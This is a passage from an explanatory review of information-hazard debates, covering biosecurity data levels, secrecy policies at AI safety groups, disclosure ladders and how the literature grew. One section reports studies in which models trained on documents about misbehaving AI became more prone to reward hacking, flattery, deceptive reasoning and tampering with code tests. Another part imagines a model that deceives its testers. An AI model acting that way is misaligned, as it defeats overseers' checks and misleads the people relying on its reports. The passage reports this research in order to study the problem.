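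Some of those researchers co-wrote *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes controlling access to the data. If an attacker can restore a model's missing abilities with the right data, filtering protects best when that data is hard to get. Bloomfield and colleagues add that controlling the data could make it safer to release models openly. Their scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it.

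| Level | What it covers | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None, though monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or evade diagnostic tests | Checks on each user's identity |
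| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Variants of viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

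Suppose a laboratory sequences the bacteria in garden soil and the viruses that infect them. Those viruses do not infect eukaryotes, so the data is BDL-0 and the laboratory can post it online. Another laboratory makes thousands of variants of a flu virus protein and measures how well each escapes human antibodies. That data is BDL-4, because flu viruses can cause pandemics and the measurements would identify variants that escape better than natural strains. The genetic sequence of the original flu virus would be BDL-1, because it does not link any change to an effect.

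This ranking is based on the assumption that models need measurements of what viruses do, since genes alone are a poor guide to how a virus behaves in a body. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If models can learn enough from sequences, most of the dangerous data would be at a level with fairly light controls. The researchers describe the levels as hypotheses that need testing, for example by training models with and without particular datasets.

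At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that lets them analyse data without taking it away. They would submit their programs, and reviewers would check the results before releasing them. The operator would stop users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. The scheme would therefore allow some models to be trained on dangerous data, as long as the models stay in a secure place.

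The proposed rules cover only newly created data, so they do nothing about dangerous data that is already public. Nobody can recall a sequence that laboratories around the world have already downloaded. New data is easier to control because somebody has to produce it first. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this takes money and expertise, while computing power and software are increasingly easy to get.

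More than 100 researchers at a fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar conference endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI, such as weapons development, but they did not endorse the five-level proposal specifically.

### Who would classify the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Unlike most earlier American rules on dangerous research, the board's rules would also cover privately funded laboratories. The board would turn the levels into specific rules that name virus families and amounts of data, so that scientists would not have to guess how to apply a phrase like "reasonably anticipated".

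A project's lead scientist would choose a level before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. The board or a group of its members would review the most worrying kinds of experiment directly. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body, as companies can already do with some decisions by US environmental and health regulators.

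The deadline and the appeal are there because of problems with how NIH committees decide who may see the genetic data of individual people. The committees can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at blocking research the committee dislikes. Appeals are difficult or impossible. An independent appeal would also go further than the reconsideration that IBBIS offers for the toxin data.

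But scientists still classify their own work first under the scheme, so it could miss a surprise like the mousepox result. Classifying a dataset again after the experiment would catch some of these surprises.

### How much is already public

One objection is that controlling new data achieves little if enough dangerous information is already online. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of this information is on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They examined only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025.

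The researchers first searched for the names of dangerous pathogens, laboratory techniques and policy terms from American and international control lists, which left 2,361 preprints (4.5%). They then used the AI model GPT-4.1 to score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine of the criteria concerned dual-use research in general, three concerned pathogens with pandemic potential, and five concerned practical details such as how to produce or modify an organism. The model scored each preprint three times, and the researchers flagged those that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

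It flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints it scored. If it flagged the 1,361 it did not score at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1% of the whole collection. The true figure could be higher, because a keyword search misses papers that describe the same work in other words, and methods sections usually contain more sensitive detail than abstracts.

It could also be much lower. Sharma and colleagues did not check the scores against human judgement on a large scale, so they report no rate of false alarms or missed papers. As two other checks, they scored 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had passed over and 500 random preprints from arXiv, a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. The average scores were 0.02 and 0.001, compared with 1.16 for the preprints the search had selected. This shows that the model can distinguish papers about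 dangerous pathogens from unrelated ones, but not that it can distinguish a hazardous virology paper from a harmless one, which is the harder and more important task.

They also measured how consistently the model scored the same preprint, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The results for the 17 criteria ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Only eight reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none quite reached the standard for reliable ones. A second AI model gave the selected preprints an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of model, and the 23% figure is best treated as one model's estimate.

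The study is still reasonable evidence that biologists openly discuss sensitive subjects. It is less relevant to the Biosecurity Data Levels, because an abstract can mention that a mutation helps a virus spread without including the thousands of measurements a model would need to learn the pattern. In Bostrom's terms, the abstracts may pose idea and attention hazards, while the levels are meant to control data hazards. Protecting new datasets can therefore still be worthwhile when such abstracts are public, though large public collections of virus measurements would weaken the case for it.

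Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers use their method to choose what to leave out of training data. Its error rates are unknown, so a developer would risk discarding useful virology and keeping some of the material it meant to remove. A screening tool can also lead an attacker to the papers it flags. Sharma and colleagues name a flagged preprint on bat coronaviruses and explain what made it sensitive, the kind of pointer Esvelt had asked scientists to avoid.

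### Outbreaks and unequal access

Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic, when researchers need to share data within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This is a sensible exception, similar to the one medRxiv made for Covid-19. However, it would not apply at the very start, when data is especially valuable but officials have not yet agreed that there is an outbreak. And once a dataset is public, nobody can restrict it again when the outbreak ends. Officials would face the same dilemma with the H5N1 flu now spreading among birds and cows as they did with the bird flu papers.

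The burden may fall most heavily on scientists in poorer countries. As with the toxin data, those at little-known institutions may struggle to get approval, and their laboratories may be unable to afford the required security. A laboratory could even contribute virus samples to a project and then find it hard to use the results. According to Sharma and colleagues, fewer than 25 countries have formal systems for overseeing dual-use research, so many scientists would have no local committee to vouch for them. Resentment could also make other countries less willing to cooperate, as most of the American advisory board feared in the bird flu dispute.

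Bloomfield and colleagues do not address this objection directly, but part of their plan would help. They want Congress to pay for a shared research environment that small laboratories could use, and a scientist who can log in remotely does not need an expensive computer. They also say the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since open data crosses borders easily. However, they expect user fees to help cover the shared system's running costs, and they do not say whether foreign scientists could use it on the same terms as Americans.

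## Secrecy in AI safety research, 2018 to 2026

Some AI safety researchers worry that their own findings are hazardous. Many of them work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. An insight that makes a system easier to steer may also make it more capable, so publishing it could help someone build a dangerous system sooner.

### Two policies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has worked on alignment since about 2003. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the usual scientific practice of publishing results unless there is a reason to withhold them.

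Soares's main reason for secrecy was that nobody can predict where a basic insight will lead. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes computing more reliable but no faster, so its discoverer could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory cannot be used on its own to recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. If MIRI's work turned out to resemble probability theory, publishing it might do harm five or ten years later.

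He also thought that the prospect of publication inhibited his colleagues. Many avoided ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and they said they thought more freely in closed rooms where everyone knew nothing would be shared. The policy let them have an idea before deciding whether it was safe to release.

Finally, Soares argued that outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's early work to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines. Most scientists could wait for Maxwell's version. But the comparison also supports publishing, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday.

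MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and show donors what they were funding. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the private research Soares was most excited about had "largely failed". The aim had been to find a new foundation for building AI systems that would be easier to align than those built by standard machine learning. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research.

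Ambitious research often fails in public too, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But outside experts might have helped Soares work out which of his three explanations was right, and other researchers cannot avoid a dead end that nobody has described to them. Secrecy also continued to cost MIRI funding. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader said that withholding most of MIRI's work was a poor way to raise money from the public, and suggested that it could at least give the type of each secret project, the hours spent on it and whether it was still active. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI preferred donors who would fund unusual experiments without a full justification of each, and that fear of speeding up AI was not why it published no complete list of its projects and spending.

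Conjecture, a London company, wrote stricter rules. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had decided as a student not to release his copy of GPT-2. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. It sorts projects into three levels: secret projects, which only named individuals may know about; private projects, which only members of named groups may know about; and public projects, which anyone may know about. Any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Employees may say that they work on secret projects, but not how many or what they concern. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job.

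The policy justifies these limits with a calculation. If each person independently has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the probability that 30 people all keep them is 0.95^30, or about 21%. For five people, it is about 77%.

Under Conjecture's rules, a private project becomes public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. Each member therefore has a veto, which risks the unilateralist's curse in reverse, where one overly cautious member blocks a publication that would do good. Conjecture accepted this risk because it considered a leak potentially catastrophic.

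Conjecture planned to review its information hazard policy every quarter. An undated version, *Information Hazard Policy*, gives job titles in place of the names of the people who would succeed Leahy as keeper of the secrets. This suggests the company kept revising the policy, but does not show that the policy prevented any harm.

### Testing the case for secrecy

The argument for withholding safety research has three premises: safety insights can speed up capabilities, rivals will use them, and publication cannot be undone.

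There is good evidence that safety work can increase capabilities. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method in 2017, and AI companies later used it to turn text predictors into chatbots that follow instructions. But the method also made models easier to control, so it is not obvious that its inventors should have kept it secret.

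It is much less clear how often this happens. The strongest critic of secrecy in the field is Beren (2023), an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, he writes that colleagues often described an idea as extremely hazardous, but when they finally told him what it was, it had been in the public literature for years, with mixed results. He adds that researchers seldom publish failures, so several doctoral students may have already tried and abandoned an idea that seems unexplored.

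The second premise is that rivals will use what safety researchers publish. Companies do read the literature, but their gain depends on how much sooner they get an idea than they would have on their own. Beren points out that capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers, share their results, and test them quickly. Suppose a safety researcher has an idea with a 5% chance of working on large models, and publishing it would give it to companies 12 months early. Their expected gain is 5% of 12 months, or about 18 days. If they would have found the idea within two months anyway, the gain is at most about three days. The researcher must then weigh those days against how much the paper would help other safety researchers.

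An average of 18 days could include a small chance of a very large effect, which is what worried MIRI. But MIRI was looking for an alternative to the machine learning methods that companies used, and it conceded that the hazard mattered less if those methods were already close to producing very powerful AI. MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone's capabilities. AI has since advanced quickly through the methods MIRI was trying to replace, so this part of its case for secrecy looks weaker than it did in 2018.

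The third premise is the most secure. Conjecture has a rule of "no take-backs", under which staff must assume that anything they have made public will stay public. A secret result can still be published later, but it may be less useful by then. MIRI itself noted that the later it released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. If the aim is to make AI safe before it becomes dangerous, a safety method published too late to be used by then does not help.

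The three premises support withholding a particular technique if it is new, works on large models and mainly adds capability. Beren agrees that someone who found a way to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet. Most ideas do not meet those conditions, so the premises are a weak basis for making secrecy the default.

### What happens when nobody can check

Beren's main objection is that people who keep an idea secret never find out whether they were right. Others cannot criticize the idea, and its owner often avoids testing it because the test would itself be capabilities research. People also gain prestige by claiming to have such an idea, since they appear both to have thought of something powerful and to be responsible. Because nobody can show that the idea is worthless, they have a strong incentive to make such claims and no reason to withdraw them. He compares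 them to socialists at a party who say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to use them.

Secrecy can also protect people in charge. A leader who says that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to share cannot be questioned about them, and a dishonest one can use the same excuse to isolate staff or threaten a whistleblower. Conjecture's rules offer only partial protection against such abuse. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional unless he were the one accused of a deliberate leak. In that case the next person in line would judge him, and the company said it might bring in outsiders.

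A common compromise is to let a trusted group see everything. Beren thinks such a group would soon have more requests than it could handle, and that most of the insights needed for alignment will come from people outside it. He rejects the idea that a lone genius will solve the problem. Claude Shannon is one exception to this view of science, since he developed most of the basic theory of information himself. But he published it in 1948, and engineers then spent decades working out how to use it.

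Beren would accept a claim that an idea is hazardous only with strong evidence that the idea advances capabilities more than a typical paper at the NeurIPS conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field, and has no bearing on safety.

Beren's first three conditions are a useful check on exaggeration, although few safety groups can afford to test an idea at scale. The fourth excludes the hardest cases. A method that helped alignment a little and capabilities enormously would fail it, so he would allow its inventor to publish, but MIRI was worried about that kind of method. His essay also relies on his own observations, and he does not count how many claims of hazard turned out to be unfounded.

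### When the secret protects a company

A non-profit that hides its work loses donors and recruits, but a company may profit from secrecy. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper said the aim was to protect the company's competitive position. The embargo could also slow the spread of dangerous techniques, so outsiders cannot infer the company's motive from the rule.

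Conjecture tried to separate safety from self-interest by stating that its policy did not cover risks to its reputation. But its examples of hazardous information include the fact that it is using a published technique to train models faster. Conjecture's reason is that disclosing this would draw attention to the technique, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. An ordinary company would also want to hide this fact from competitors.

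Secrecy about risks is more troubling than secrecy about techniques. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, NeurIPS 2025) compares AI companies with tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical firms. It describes four ways a firm can keep people from learning about a danger. The firm can influence which studies get done, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging the risk at all.

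The comparison with tobacco concerns incentives and does not establish that any AI company has behaved as badly. It does show why rules about publication are not enough, since a company that never runs an experiment that might reveal a risk has no results to disclose. The remedies Ezell and Bucknall discuss therefore include requiring companies to carry out experiments, as well as outside risk assessments, better protection for whistleblowers, narrower rights to confidentiality and changes to legal liability. Some of these could conflict. Heavier liability may make a firm more careful, but also reluctant to look for problems that could later be held against it in court.

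Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, call companies' internal and often private development of AI a threat to society. On this view, secrecy is itself dangerous because a powerful system can do harm inside a company before the public knows it exists.

Both sides can be right, because they often have different information in mind. Suppose a company finds that its model deceives testers in 3% of trials, and discovers prompts that reliably trigger the deception. Regulators and customers need to know the rate but not the prompts, which might help someone provoke the behaviour deliberately. Publishing the rate and giving the prompts to a few independent testers would meet most of the concerns on both sides, whereas a company that also withheld the rate as an information hazard would be protecting itself.

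### Navaie's disclosure ladder

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University points out that drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish their trial plans and data on side effects. He wants safety researchers to publish the equivalent evidence for their claims, and he proposes four levels of disclosure for the rest.

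| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results |
| L1, public with cuts | The same, without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason for the cuts |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who repeat the work or try to break it |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

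Navaie requires a committee to decide on each restriction, with at least the project's lead scientist, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. A company can use its own safety team in place of the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary. But it still needs a named external reviewer when it claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure or deception. If the claim would justify releasing a model, Navaie requires a standing body with recorded minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research on people.

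The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts. Suppose a university team invents a way to detect when a model is planning to deceive its users. It then finds that the same measurements can identify the most useful training data, which cuts the cost of training by a third. The form might read as follows:

1. *Threat model.* Any large AI company could use the data-selection method to train more powerful models for the same money, probably within weeks.
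2. *Plausibility and size of harm.* The saving appeared in three small models. The team thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it would hold for a large one, in which case the effect on the whole industry would be considerable.
3. *Possible safeguards.* The team can publish the detector's accuracy and error rates without the data-selection results. A skilled reader might still guess the connection from the detector's code.
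4. *Level of disclosure.* The paper appears at L1, without the data-selection results. Two outside groups receive the code at L2 so that they can test the detector.
5. *Re-evaluation.* The committee will reconsider in 12 months, or as soon as somebody else publishes a similar method.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The team also publishes a log entry with the level, the kinds of material withheld, the re-evaluation date and the committee members' names. Anyone can challenge the decision, even after that date. At least half of the second committee's members must be new.

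The form would prevent some of the abuses Beren describes. A researcher who claimed to have a dangerous idea would have to explain to two other people how it would be misused and by whom. The fixed date would also prevent a restriction from continuing just because nobody thought to end it, a safeguard MIRI's policy lacked.

The public log can itself reveal hazardous information. If the hypothetical team records that it has withheld "results on training efficiency", it tells every AI company that a detector of deception can make training more efficient. A vaguer entry, such as "some secondary results", would reveal less but be harder to dispute. Conjecture hid even the number of its secret projects, which left outsiders with nothing to challenge. Navaie's ladder has no level for a finding whose existence alone is hazardous to reveal.

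He also recognises that a laboratory that adopts the rules alone will be at a disadvantage to its competitors. He therefore wants conferences to accept only papers that follow the rules, and funders to set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute important claims.

### What ten papers can show

Navaie examined ten alignment papers, as a pilot for a larger study, to find out how well the field checks its work. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. Only one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim.

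It is striking that none of the ten papers had independent verification, but the sample is small. If a fifth of all alignment papers had it, a random sample of ten would still include no such paper about 11% of the time. Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8% and concludes that independent verification cannot be common, which is reasonable if the ten papers are typical. He was also the only person who scored them, and a second reader might have scored them differently.

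A larger problem is that he counted only checks cited in the paper itself, while other teams usually replicate a paper after it appears. The pilot therefore shows that authors seldom arrange outside checks before they publish, but not how many of the claims someone checked later or whether fear of information hazards contributed to the lack of checking.

Navaie separately scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on each of his principles. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his own scores average 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups. A score of 1 means that the authors checked their work thoroughly but no outsider confirmed it. Navaie plans to have two people score at least 30 papers, which would give a better estimate.

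### Texts that are hazardous because models read them

Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether writing about misbehaving AI can cause AI to misbehave. Language models are trained on text that includes novels about murderous computers and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A model might learn from these to associate AI with such behavior, and then behave that way itself. This would resemble Bostrom's template hazard, except that a machine would be copying the bad example.

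In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers working with Anthropic gave models extra training on invented documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Some of the documents described Anthropic's model Claude as a frequent cheat, but none contained examples of cheating that a model could copy. Models trained on those documents became somewhat more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to tamper with the tests used to check their code. Further training that companies normally use removed the most serious behaviour.

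Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea from the start of training in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, then had the models choose between actions in written scenarios. Models trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

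The second experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the models' training data from the beginning. But its models were small by current standards, and choosing a good action in a written scenario is easier than behaving well during a long task. Both teams used artificial documents, many about events that never happened. Bostrom's definition of information hazards covers only true information, so it excludes false stories, but an accurate paper about a deceptive model could have a similar effect if a model learns the deceptive behavior from it.

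One remedy is to filter such texts out of the training data. Authors can help by adding a distinctive string of characters to a document so that developers can find and remove it automatically. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody copies the text without it. As in virology, withholding information can also hinder defensive work, since a model trained without texts about deceptive AI may be less useful to people trying to detect it.

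The results of Tice and colleagues suggest another remedy, adding many more accounts of AI behaving well to training data. Safety researchers could then keep publishing their findings for people to read and criticise. Developers would have to check that the added accounts changed how a model behaves in real work, as well as which answers it picks in tests.

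## How much the literature has grown, and why

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of papers that use "information hazard" or "infohazard", or of citations of Bostrom's 2011 paper. Scholars who write about dangerous knowledge now focus much more on AI than they did in 2011, but it is unclear how much more they write overall. The available figures cover related subjects, and two of them show a decline.

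### The available counts

The best available citation count for Bostrom's typology paper is 57, from *Nick Bostrom*, an undated profile on the ranking website AcademicInfluence. The newest works on the profile date from 2022, so the count is probably from about then, which would mean roughly five citations a year. The count is probably too low, because the profile lists only 611 for his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). The typology has more citations there than the paper on the unilateralist's curse (22), but fewer than the model of an AI race (103). A single total doesn't show whether interest was rising, or in which fields.

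The closest thing to an annual count covers biosecurity. In *Global trends in bioterrorism and biosecurity research publications (1997–2025)*, Mulakoli, Gesaka and Mbataru (2026) found 1,222 English-language articles, reviews and conference papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. Each matched at least one of "bioterrorism", "biological terrorism" and "biological warfare", and at least one of "biosecurity", "biosafety" and "biodefense". Output began to rise sharply around 2000, peaked at 112 in 2004, and has been between 28 and 41 a year since 2017. Medicine accounts for 577 of the records, social sciences for 265, and biochemistry and genetics for 258, with some records in more than one field. Computer science is not among the top five fields.

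Much of this research has little to do with what scientists should publish. The most cited paper, from 2001, tells doctors how to recognise and treat victims of botulinum toxin used as a weapon. Its lead author, Stephen Arnon, later withheld the type H sequence. The search would find a hospital's biodefense plan for a bioterrorism attack but not Bostrom's paper, whose title and abstract contain none of the six terms. It may also have included some journalism. Mulakoli and colleagues excluded news articles, but Martin Enserink, a journalist at *Science*, is the second most prolific author on their list, with 13 records.

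Online forums provide another rough measure. On LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers post, the tag page for Bostrom's term listed 58 posts on 26 August 2026.

| | To 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 9 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Title mentions AI, AGI or alignment | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Members apply the tag themselves, sometimes to posts older than the term (one dates from 2007), and they may not have tagged the newest posts yet. The numbers are also small enough for one enthusiast to affect them. For example, one member wrote two of the 2020 posts, two days apart.

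The results of even a careful search depend heavily on the search terms. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), researchers tried two lists of terms on three academic databases. Of the results they checked, 13.4% were relevant with the first list and 24.8% with the second. They used the second list, found 1,781 documents and kept 86. They sorted the risks into 13 categories, none called "information hazard". The effect of AI on biological and chemical weapons comes under "warfare".

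Philosophers also discuss the subject under other names. A search for "information hazard" could easily miss three papers listed on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. A 2022 paper by Rosa Senent Julián and Diego Bueso Acevedo is about "forbidden knowledge" in machine learning. Torsten Wilholt asks in a 2023 paper when bans and moratoria on harmful research are appropriate. Christopher Bobier and Daniel Hurst try to clarify the term "dual use research of concern" in a 2024 paper.

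### More papers about everything

Researchers now publish more papers overall, so a rising count of papers on information hazards would not by itself show rising interest. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv, for example, have grown for years. Suppose an archive received 20,000 papers in one month of 2024, of which 20 mentioned information hazards, and 40,000 in the same month of 2026, of which 40 did. The count would have doubled, but the share would still be one paper in a thousand.

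The share can also mislead if the mix of fields changes. Suppose only AI papers mention information hazards, and one in 500 does. If AI accounts for 10,000 of the 20,000 papers in 2024, 20 papers mention them, or 0.1% of the total. If it accounts for 30,000 of the 40,000 in 2026, 60 papers do, or 0.15%. The overall share has risen, although the rate among AI papers has not changed. A fair comparison would use the share within each field.

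The same correction makes the biosecurity figures look weaker. Scientists now publish more papers overall than in 2017, so a steady 28 to 41 biosecurity papers a year is a shrinking share of the total.

### How the term came to mean a privacy leak

Counts also go wrong when a term changes meaning. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks under six headings, including "information hazards". It quoted Bostrom's definition, and its first examples, such as telling someone how to cover up a crime, fit that definition well. But the three risks listed under the heading all concern secrets that a model might reveal. The model might leak private information from its training data, correctly infer private facts about a person, or leak or infer other sensitive information, such as a business secret or a military strategy.

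One example of a leak is the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Inference is different because the private fact does not have to be in the data. A model might work out a user's religion or sexual orientation from the way they write, using patterns in other people's text. Developers can reduce leaks by removing private details before training, but to prevent inference they have to stop the model from making certain kinds of guess.

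Bostrom's definition covers these cases, since he also counted lost privacy and stolen trade secrets as hazards. But Weidinger and colleagues grouped risks by how they arise, so they put help with weapons or harmful code under "malicious uses", where a person sets out to do harm. A working protocol for a pandemic virus is a standard example of an information hazard for biologists, but a chatbot that gave it to a terrorist would fall under "malicious uses" in this list. The categories overlap, because the section on information hazards also mentions models that reveal unrepaired software flaws to attackers. That section also discusses people who suffer because a model guesses wrongly about them, a harm that Bostrom's definition excludes because the guess is false.

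Later test sets kept the heading "information hazards" and used it mainly for private or sensitive information. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains 939 questions that a responsible chatbot should refuse or handle with care, and takes five of its headings from Weidinger and colleagues. Of the 248 questions under "information hazards", 136 are requests for sensitive information about organisations or governments and 112 are requests for private information about individuals. Requests for help with illegal activities are among the 243 questions under "malicious uses".

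Other researchers then adopted the category. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same questions and describes information hazards as risks from a model's use of "private or safety-critical information". *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) has graders check whether an answer might disclose, for example, personal information, trade secrets or the minutes of internal meetings. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a Japanese test set, matches information hazards to the "privacy" and "intellectual property" categories in AILuminate, a public standard for testing AI safety. It matches AILuminate's weapons category to "malicious uses" instead.

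Two newer projects test for the same leaks without using the term. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) puts them under "privacy and data misuse". *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups privacy with intellectual property as "information that should not leak". The privacy meaning may be fading, though two projects are too few to establish a trend. The older meaning is still in use. In July 2026, Navaie wrote about "infohazard" exceptions for material that researchers may withhold.

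A search that mixes the two meanings of "information hazard" can badly overstate growth. Suppose it finds 30 papers from 2021, all about dangerous knowledge in Bostrom's wider sense, and 90 from 2024, of which 50 are privacy tests. The total has tripled, but the number of papers using the wider sense has risen only from 30 to 40.

Some forum members use the term more narrowly, for information that harms the person who learns it. The forum post *What are information hazards* calls this a misuse and suggests "knowledge hazards" for such cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued the opposite in a 2022 LessWrong post titled "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info". By December 2022, another member was writing about "exfohazards", a term that a search for "infohazard" would miss.

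### What the timing suggests about causes

There is good evidence that AI changed what people write about. Nobody could debate the release of GPT-2 before 2019, or test whether chatbots help beginners make weapons before capable chatbots existed. Biologists have also made AI part of their subject. *Biotechnology and AI* (2026), a book with "information hazards" in its subtitle, came out of a NATO workshop. In one chapter, Esvelt, Epstein, Oye and others define information hazards in terms of computational models as well as biological data.

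It is harder to show that AI has increased the total amount of writing. On LessWrong, 12 of the 13 posts from 2022 appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the chatbot boom did not cause that year's rise. Posts then fell to four a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI kept advancing. Titles about AI increased from two of 13 in 2020 to eight of 13 in 2023. This fits a change of subject better than steady growth, although researchers may also have moved from the forum to journals or private groups.

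Biological attacks and disputes match the rises and falls in the biosecurity count better. Mulakoli and colleagues attribute the 2004 peak to the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. A three-year delay is plausible, since researchers need time to win grants, do the work and publish it. But output began to rise around 2000, so the attacks cannot have started the increase. The journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* published unusually many papers in 2011 and 2012, during the dispute over the bird flu papers, but nobody has checked how many of them were about that dispute.

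The evidence that COVID-19 contributed to the growth is weaker. Mulakoli and colleagues link the pandemic to a slight rise in annual output from 2020, but output stayed far below its 2004 peak. The pandemic does not obviously explain the burst of LessWrong posts in 2020 either. Eight of the 13 appeared before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and none has a title that mentions the virus, though it was already in the news.

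Much of the early theory probably came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005 with Bostrom as director. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, co-wrote both the paper on the unilateralist's curse and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. The institute closed in April 2024, but new work continued to appear. RAND's disclosure framework, the *Science* paper on toxins and the *Deep Ignorance* experiments all came out in 2025. This suggests that the field did not depend on the institute, though the evidence is imperfect because former staff and students can continue the work elsewhere.

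The influence of funders is still a guess. Mulakoli and colleagues argue that security threats create funding opportunities, which is likely, but they counted papers, not grants. A better test would compare the dates and subjects of grants with those of the papers that followed.

Forums helped spread the idea. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry on Bostrom's concept dates from June 2012, a year after his paper. Nonlinear, an organisation that starts projects meant to benefit the long-term future, later published a reading list first made for its own staff. The list draws largely on forum posts, and Nonlinear estimated that a newcomer could read the summaries and the most important posts in one to four hours. Academic work also reaches forum readers through LessWrong posts, such as those about Shevlane and Dafoe's framework and Bricman's hashing method. But nobody has traced how many academic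 papers began as forum discussions, so it is unclear whether forums enlarged the academic literature or mainly gave it more readers.

New journals explain little of the growth. Mulakoli and colleagues report a steady rise in papers in *Health Security*, but that journal is *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* under a new name. Workshops have a more visible effect because they often lead to publications. The toxin-screening study grew out of Horvitz's preparations for a 2023 workshop, and the NATO meeting resulted in a book.

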